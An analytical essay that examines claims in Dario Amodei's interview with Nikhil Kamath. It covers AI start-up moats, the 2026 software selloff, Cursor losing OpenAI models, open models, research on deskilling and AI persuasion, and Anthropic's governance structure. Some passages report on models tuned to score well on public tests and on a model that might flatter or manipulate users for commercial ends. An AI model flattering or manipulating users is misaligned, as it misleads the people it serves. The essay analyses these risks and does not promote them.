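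The statement about finance was doubtful when he made it. Earlier in the conversation, when Kamath said he was using Claude to research stock markets, Amodei told him that "we even have an optimized Claude for financial services". That spring, Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* announced ten ready-made agents for jobs such as preparing client pitches, closing monthly accounts and checking financial statements before an audit.

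One of the ten does the kind of regulatory work that Amodei had described as a barrier. Banks have to establish who their customers are, partly to prevent money laundering, through checks known as KYC ("know your customer"). Anthropic's agent assembles the file, reviews the documents and passes difficult cases to the bank's compliance staff. Anthropic was also working with FIS, which supplies technology to thousands of financial institutions, on an agent meant to cut money-laundering investigations from days to minutes.

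Amodei was right in the narrow sense that Anthropic had not become a bank, so a founder with a banking licence has something Anthropic doesn't offer. Employees at Anthropic's customers also still had to approve the work before anyone filed it or acted on it. They had good reason to check, since the model Anthropic recommended scored 64.37% on a test of financial tasks, the best result at the time. But a founder selling KYC software to banks now competes with Anthropic, and Amodei's example would have badly misled that founder.

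The agents also support his warning about wrappers. Each consists mainly of written instructions, connections to data and extra copies of Claude for particular subtasks. Customers on any paid plan can use them as plug-ins at no extra cost, so a start-up that sells something similar has to compete with tools those customers can already use.

### The fall in software shares

Investors had reacted to the Cowork plug-ins before Amodei and Kamath met. Anthropic released them on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday, 3 February, shares in software and data companies were falling sharply in the United States and Europe. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18% at one point, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* reports that Thomson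 Reuters fell 16% for the day, while RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which also sell legal information, fell 14% and 13%. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, puts the total loss at a trillion dollars.

The plug-ins were probably not the only cause. Indyk and Masoni, writing for Reuters, called the legal plug-in "one catalyst", and Morningstar notes that fears about AI had weighed on the three legal publishers since the summer of 2025.

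It is also odd that investors sold shares in these companies in particular. Thomson Reuters owns a large collection of legal material, while the plug-in helped companies' own lawyers with work such as reviewing contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) argued that the companies in trouble were those selling little more than a wrapper. Investors also kept funding legal AI start-ups. The Law Gazette reports that Lawhive raised $60 million two days after the fall, though its investors had probably decided before the plug-ins came out, since funding rounds take weeks to negotiate. It also reports that Legora was in talks to raise $400 million. But an old company can lose more from a new technology than a start-up can, because it already has high prices and profits to defend.

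The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Traders feared that companies would use AI to build their own software more cheaply, and called the drop the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which companies rent over the internet.

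After falling 26%, the index recovered its losses within six months, which took a 35% rise. By 6 October it was at its highest since November 2025 and up 5% for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast for the industry's profit growth in 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%, and several said the fears had been overdone.

The recovery was very uneven. By late November the index was slightly down for the year again, according to *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a Financial Times article published in Arabic. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89%, partly because AI had made hacking a bigger worry. But Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was down 58%.

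Investors told the newspaper that private data and many customers gave some companies a moat. This sounds like Amodei's advice, but Salesforce and Intuit have plenty of both. Saying that a company had a moat after its shares have recovered is much easier than telling beforehand whether its customers will stay. The strategist Brian Mulberry told Jose that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

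### Harvey and Robin AI

Harvey did well in the months after Kamath mentioned it. In September 2026 it raised $550 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). It had more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, or roughly $130,000 per customer. It also bought Guardrails AI, whose software checks what models produce (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*).

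Harvey does fairly well on the first question in the test. A law firm that switched to plain Claude would have to connect its own documents, set up its own procedures and retrain its lawyers. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes the company as building a platform and infrastructure for legal work, which would be harder to replace than a chatbot. Harvey does worse on the other questions, because model companies employ lawyers and can hire more. Its valuation, at nearly 39 times its revenue, is also better evidence of what investors expect than of whether customers will stay.

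Robin AI had much in common with Harvey but failed. The London company used Claude to review contracts and employed lawyers who did some of the work for clients. In late 2025 it could not raise the money it needed and broke up. Scissero, another legal technology company, bought the part that relied on Robin's lawyers.

Anthropic's legal plug-in can't have caused this, because it did not exist yet. Robin also had the expertise that Amodei recommends, so it was more than a thin wrapper. But Harvey and other competitors had lawyers too, and more money. A moat has to keep out other start-ups as well as the model's supplier, but the four questions deal mostly with the supplier.

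### Cursor and the power of a supplier

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, would have failed the third question from the start, since every model company writes code. A founder who followed the test strictly would never have started it, but it became one of the most valuable companies built on other people's models. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI business, agreed in June 2026 to buy it for $60 billion in shares. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 14 August and that Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue from then to the end of September. That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

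Part of Cursor's appeal was that it let developers choose between models from competing companies, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. Cursor's sale to SpaceX put that choice at risk. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time if Cursor changed owners, and that Musk's companies had broken OpenAI's terms before. OpenAI also said it would not supply Cursor with its next model, Astra, at all. OpenAI sells a competing coding tool, Codex, so losing Cursor as a customer had some advantages for it.

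Kamath had worried that a supplier would copy a successful product, but a supplier can also withdraw its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. A clause like OpenAI's can also reduce what a start-up is worth, because a buyer has to consider which models the product might lose. The test therefore needs a fifth question: could the product survive if its main supplier withdrew?

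Cursor built Grok 4.5 with Musk's AI business in July. On 30 November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build but kept the software that gives models their tools and guides them through a task. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits that software for Cursor's popularity. The command-line version also works with models from Anthropic and Google and with several open models. OpenAI extended access past the November deadline without giving a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

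The rebuilt product is also a reason to doubt that software protects a company from competitors. SpaceX said that a small team used AI agents to rewrite it in weeks instead of the usual months. If Cursor's own staff can do that, its competitors can too.

### Whether to build on open models

Later in the interview, Kamath suggested that founders could avoid depending on a supplier by using open models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. He mentioned two Chinese models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek, and asked whether founders should always choose open models, since this might help them keep their revenue.

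Amodei answered that many such models, especially Chinese ones, did well on public tests because their developers had optimised them for those tests. When someone made a "held-back" test, with unpublished questions, the same models did much worse. He did not name the test.

Held-back tests do catch this problem. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular public test. Several models scored noticeably lower on these, while the leading models dropped very little. Some of the clearest drops were in models from Microsoft and the French company Mistral, so developers outside China had the problem too. The test predates the models Kamath asked about. A founder can get better evidence by trying each model on a hundred of the start-up's own tasks, which no developer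 could have trained on.

Amodei also said the Chinese models were "distilled" from those of the big American laboratories. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The day before the episode came out, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek but not the maker of GLM-5, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Americans also distill other companies' models. According to OpenAI, Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had broken OpenAI's terms, and the news report OpenAI links to says xAI did so by distilling OpenAI's models. How a model was trained matters for law and for fairness between companies, but a founder can't judge from it how well the model works.

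By late 2026, the best open models were still Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is six months, an open model in December can do roughly what the best closed models could do in June. That lag is a serious handicap for a product that depends on the newest abilities, but it doesn't matter for one that summarises customers' emails, a task models have done well for years.

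Amodei mainly argued that customers care far more about quality than price. He compared choosing a model to choosing between the best programmer in the world and the 10,000th best. Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers agree with him. But most companies hire a programmer who is good enough for the job at a salary they can afford.

In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of model intelligence. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

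Suppose one model costs $1 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs 2 cents and succeeds 70% of the time. The cheaper model saves 98 cents per task but fails on 20 more tasks in every hundred, so it is the better choice if fixing a failure costs less than $4.90. Correcting a wrongly sorted email costs less than that, but a missed clause in a lease could cost thousands. Amodei did limit his claim that price matters little to differences "within a range", and a fiftyfold difference may well fall outside it. He also claimed that having the best model is the only thing that matters in the long term, which is much too strong for routine work.

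None of this fully answers Kamath's question about how a founder could keep the revenue. An open model solves the problem Cursor had, because no supplier can withdraw a copy that a start-up has already downloaded. But it doesn't give the start-up a lasting advantage, since every competitor can download the same model. A founder in JP Nagar could use the best closed model for the difficult steps and a cheap open one for the rest, and build the product so that either can be replaced. Building it that way from the start is much easier than doing so within the eleven weeks' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor.

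## Whether AI will make people "stupider"

According to The Singju Post's transcript, Kamath suggested that every innovation kills a human skill, as calculators may have killed arithmetic and writing may have weakened memory, and asked Amodei "what muscle is AI killing?" Amodei wasn't sure. He said he still did sums in his head, such as multiplying the number of users by what each one paid, because that fitted into his thinking better than using a calculator. But he said people could lose important skills if they weren't careful, and gave the example of students who have AI write their essays, which he called cheating. He also said Anthropic's research had found that some ways of using AI cause programmers to lose skills and others don't.

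Kamath then asked whether humans would become "stupider as a race" in the next decade. Amodei answered that if "we deploy it carelessly, then yes, people could become stupider". He added that people can still learn something even if AI will always be better at it, and that this was a choice for companies, individuals and society. A headline that omits the "if" turns his warning into a prediction. Kamath's blurb includes the question of whether people will become "measurably stupider", although neither man had discussed how to measure it.

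### What "stupider" could mean

A café owner who lets AI plan the staff rota has handed over a task. If she later can't plan one herself, she has lost a skill, which is called deskilling. Her new assistant, who has only ever seen AI plan the rota, never learned the skill. Neither is stupider in the ordinary sense unless they also get worse at reasoning in general, for example at noticing that a supplier's excuse makes no sense.

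Handing over a task does little harm if AI keeps doing it well and nobody needs the skill for anything else. Losing a skill is more serious, but people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Someone who never learned it has nothing to relearn and may not notice AI's mistakes. A decline in general reasoning ability would be the worst outcome, and it is closest to what 56% of Americans feared in Anthropic's survey. It would also undermine the critical thinking that Amodei recommended to young people. However, most experiments so far are about people who never learned a skill.

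### Calculators and writing

Researchers have tested Kamath's calculator example in schools. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in mathematics lessons. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. But in fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, regular use seemed to hold average pupils back. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils were tested without them.

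These pupils were still learning arithmetic in class, so the studies aren't evidence about adults who haven't done long division since school. With a calculator, a pupil still has to decide which numbers to multiply in a word problem, whereas a chatbot can read the whole question and give the answer.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful because they would stop exercising their memories. The king was probably right about memorising, since few people today can recite a long poem. But writing also let people work through arguments too long to hold in their heads. A tool can weaken one skill and still make people better thinkers, provided they put the effort it saves into something harder.

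### Programmers learning something new

Amodei was probably referring to an experiment Anthropic had published a month earlier. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two small tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

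The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because programmers increasingly check code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

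Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
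| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. This fits Amodei's claim that the effect depends on how people use the model. But the programmers chose their own methods, so the better ones may have asked better questions. Each row also has too few people to show which method is best.

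The experiment doesn't show the deskilling "in terms of writing code" that Amodei described. The participants had no skill with Trio to lose, and the quiz left out code-writing questions. The quiz measured how much they had learned a few minutes earlier, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

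Today's agents may make the problem worse. Some participants spent several minutes working out what to ask, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that this helped them learn. They expect an agent that completes the whole task to reduce learning more because it requires less of this thinking. In a later survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that when they used AI, they read documentation less often and learned fewer programming languages, or learned them more superficially. They said they were getting better at designing software and directing agents instead. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often they will need to understand the code themselves.

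### Answers and hints in mathematics

School pupils show the same difference between getting the work done and learning from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand pupils. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions meant to protect learning. The trial ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

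Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, and those with the special tutor solved 127% more. In a later test without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The special tutor, which gave hints but not answers, largely avoided this harm. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that pupils who used it did no better on the test than those who had practised alone.

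Using AI can affect adults' own performance within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

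This comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants. The second experiment tested everyone before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse and gave up more often after losing AI.

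In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain the whole difference. Participants were also paid the same whether or not their answers were right, so some may still have been able to do the fractions but lost the patience to do them without AI.

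AI can also teach people well. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A more capable model may not be a better teacher, since it is also better at giving away the answer. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, although the versions it compared are now old.

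### Doctors before and after AI

To show that people lose a skill by using AI, researchers have to test them before they start using it and again afterward, without it. The best-known attempt comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".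 This may be because doctors who expect the computer to point things out search the screen less. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI.

The doctors may also have been busier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. He also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients also differed, and Zhou thinks adjusting for the known differences probably didn't remove all of their effect.

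A longer trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
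|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI, with a likely range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was a 31% drop in the odds of finding an adenoma. A loss that large seems unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

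Both results may be right. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial also had few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and called that evidence an early signal.

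### Whether people reason less well in general

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is the experiment cited most often in this debate. They had 54 people write essays over several sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity through scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and some of the differences remained. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt".

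In a comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a moderate effect reliably. Only 18 completed the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. Weaker brain connections may also reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. The search-engine group quoted their essays as well as the group with no tools did, so relying on a tool isn't enough to cause the problem.

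It is also unsurprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. An executive might not remember the wording of a speech written by an assistant, but that wouldn't mean the executive's brain had declined. The study shows that people who had AI write their essays engaged less with them, not that they reasoned worse about anything else.

*PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million exchanges with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than a quiz taken minutes later, though other things also changed for students in those years.

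*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that a firmer answer is hard to get because AI companies can see what millions of people ask for but not what they learn, and the experiments that can measure learning involve only small groups. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. Measuring general reasoning would be harder still, because researchers would have to follow people for years and compare them with similar people who don't use AI, and such people are becoming difficult to find. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, weak evidence that experts lose skills, and no good evidence yet that AI has made people stupider.

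Amodei's warning still matters because people often use AI carelessly. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that neither seniority nor experience with AI automatically made students use it responsibly. It raises the possibility that students who delegate their thinking get worse at it and so delegate more. Anthropic points to the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, but users in a hurry have little reason to switch them on. Schools could require such a mode. Employers are less likely to, since it would slow work immediately and the benefit may go to the worker's next employer.

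### A model that knows its user

Earlier in the conversation, Amodei had raised another danger of relying on AI. Kamath had connected Claude to his files, email and calendar, and said he was sometimes surprised by how well it knew him. Amodei replied that one of his co-founders had given Claude a diary of his thoughts and fears, and that Claude had guessed at other fears he hadn't written down and was mostly right.

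This anecdote is weak evidence because people readily accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. A better test would be to mix Claude's guesses with guesses based on another co-founder's diary and see whether the writer could tell which were about him.

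Amodei thought a model that knows someone well could be "a sort of angel on your shoulder" and help that person live better. It could also exploit or manipulate the person for someone else's purposes, or sell their data. He gave this risk as one reason Anthropic didn't like the idea of advertising, saying "if you're not paying for the product, you're the product".

He is right about the incentive. Advertisers pay to change what people buy, so a company that sells advertising earns more when its model changes what its users buy. But the slogan is too simple. Many people use Claude without paying, and Anthropic covers the cost from its other income. A subscription company also has a reason to influence its users, because it earns more if they stay, and a model that flatters them may keep them longer than one that tells them they are wrong.

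*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters most here because getting someone to give money is close to what an advertiser wants.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

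This is reassuring about a model that quietly pushes a political agenda, but less so about advertising. Economic policy may rarely come up when someone wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, but people often ask an assistant directly which laptop or insurance policy to buy. Many of them have no strong opinion, so an advertiser might only need to change which product the model names first.

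## Power in the hands of a few companies

Early in the interview, Kamath told Amodei that he was "probably the most relevant person in the world" and asked whether someone who had been on his way to becoming a teacher was "best equipped" for that position. In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei never quite answers. He first pointed to others who matter, including chip makers, rival AI companies, governments and civil society. He then called the question fair and said there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading companies that grow so fast. He said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with power concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident".

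When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn, it was more confident. It called its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

### Four kinds of concentration

Amodei didn't say which kind of power he meant. He could have meant market share, control within a company, personal wealth or political influence, and a change that reduces one of these may not affect the others.

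Amodei gave a rough idea of market share when he said that a California law for the biggest developers applied only to Anthropic and "three or four other companies". Customers with four or five suppliers can still switch, but OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor shows how much trouble one supplier can cause.

In January, Amodei had warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Anthropic's seven founders have far less. Each owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Together they own about 9% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares,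 which would leave each with about $4 billion.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the founders' influence, since seven people would still have decided where some $112 billion went. Lichtenberg explains that a founder could also give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Political influence doesn't depend on personal wealth, because a company can draft a law and pay to promote it.

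### Whether it happened "by accident"

Luck explains a good deal about who leads these companies. Amodei had planned to become a professor, but he left academia because AI research needed more computing power than universities could offer. That need for computing power is no accident, though, and it is also a large part of why there are so few leading companies. Amodei came close to admitting this when he told Kamath that he was trying to preserve a balance of power "against the natural grain of this technology".

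The scaling laws make it increasingly expensive to stay at the front. Anthropic raised $95 billion from private investors in the first half of 2026. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion, though it had planned for existing shareholders to sell some of them. Even so, investors expect it to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A newcomer would need investors with as much money and patience.

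Many of those backers are already powerful. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes how much two of the largest technology companies had at stake. Both also rent computing power to AI developers, and Google makes competing models. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) is about this kind of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Anthropic and Google are rivals, but Google gains when Anthropic does well, so counting companies overstates how many independent centres of power there are.

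An early lead helps too. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. By his account, this gave the world a few more months and "probably" lost Anthropic the lead among consumers. If so, a few months at the right moment can decide who has the most users for years. But Anthropic was founded about five years after OpenAI, so people with enough money and experience can overcome a late start. Its founders also had an advantage that owed little to chance, because several of them had worked out the scaling laws and so knew earlier than most people what a large investment in compute would achieve.

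Some evidence points the other way. The best open models were only months behind in late 2026, which suggests that following the leaders is much easier than becoming a leader. Better methods have also lately contributed more to progress than larger training runs. Still, if Amodei had stayed at Stanford, someone else would probably be running one of four or five enormous AI companies. "Almost overnight" has proved more accurate, since Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled in the nine months after February.

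### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Amodei named government regulation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as checks on this power. He called the trust "some check on what one single person is doing".

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets directors give up some profit, but shareholders normally elect the directors and can replace any who give up too much. The trust is meant to solve this problem by holding a special kind of stock, called Class T, that carries the right to elect directors. At first it could elect one of the five, then two and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*,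 2023). The increases depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

The trust has places for five trustees and had four in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment that the trustees own no shares in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

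*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors, and replace the ones they had elected if those directors refused to act. The directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trust time to act.

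### What the October filing added

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. It describes five classes of stock, which separate voting power from financial ownership to an unusual degree.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, other investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
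| F | A company owned by the founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

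If a shareholder proposed that Anthropic publish the trust's rules and every Class A shareholder voted in favour, the founders could still defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9% with their single Class F share. Selling more stock wouldn't change this, because new shares would only divide the 49.9% among more people.

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the founders' share determines who gets the other three seats. Before the offering, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders therefore gained control of the investors' seat, while the trust kept its majority. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.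 Amodei, as one of seven founders, thus had more power within a year of saying he was uncomfortable with its concentration.

The founders vote their share as a group. Four of the seven can decide how to use it, and if they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, if only three were left, two of them could control the share's votes.

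According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms after the founders' share is gone. This slows a hostile takeover, but it also makes directors harder to replace even when there is good reason to.

### Whether the trust is a real check

Amodei made only a modest claim for the trust, and on paper the structure supports it. Four directors can outvote three and dismiss him, and neither he nor the shareholders can remove the four in an ordinary vote. He also has less personal control than some of his rivals. SpaceX concentrated power in Elon Musk when it sold shares to the public, whereas Amodei has to persuade at least three of his co-founders. He owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). Ordinary investors can't outvote the founders, so they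 can't force Anthropic to release a model that its directors consider unsafe.

The trust lost its majority in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned. His seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, whom the trust is supposed to check, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

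Outsiders also can't easily tell how secure the trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the filing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms the company had not published. The writer known as loops later found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders do this without the trust's consent. Any such power would have to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret in October. If the power exists and depends on a general shareholder vote, investors could no longer use it without the founders, but the founders would already have half the votes they would need.

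OpenAI's experience suggests a more serious weakness. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at Anthropic has the power to say no when its mission conflicts with its profits. Its investors have less formal power than the founders, but its employees could still threaten to leave. All seven founders have stayed since 2021, and one is Amodei's sister. If the board dismissed Amodei, the other six and much of the staff might side with him.

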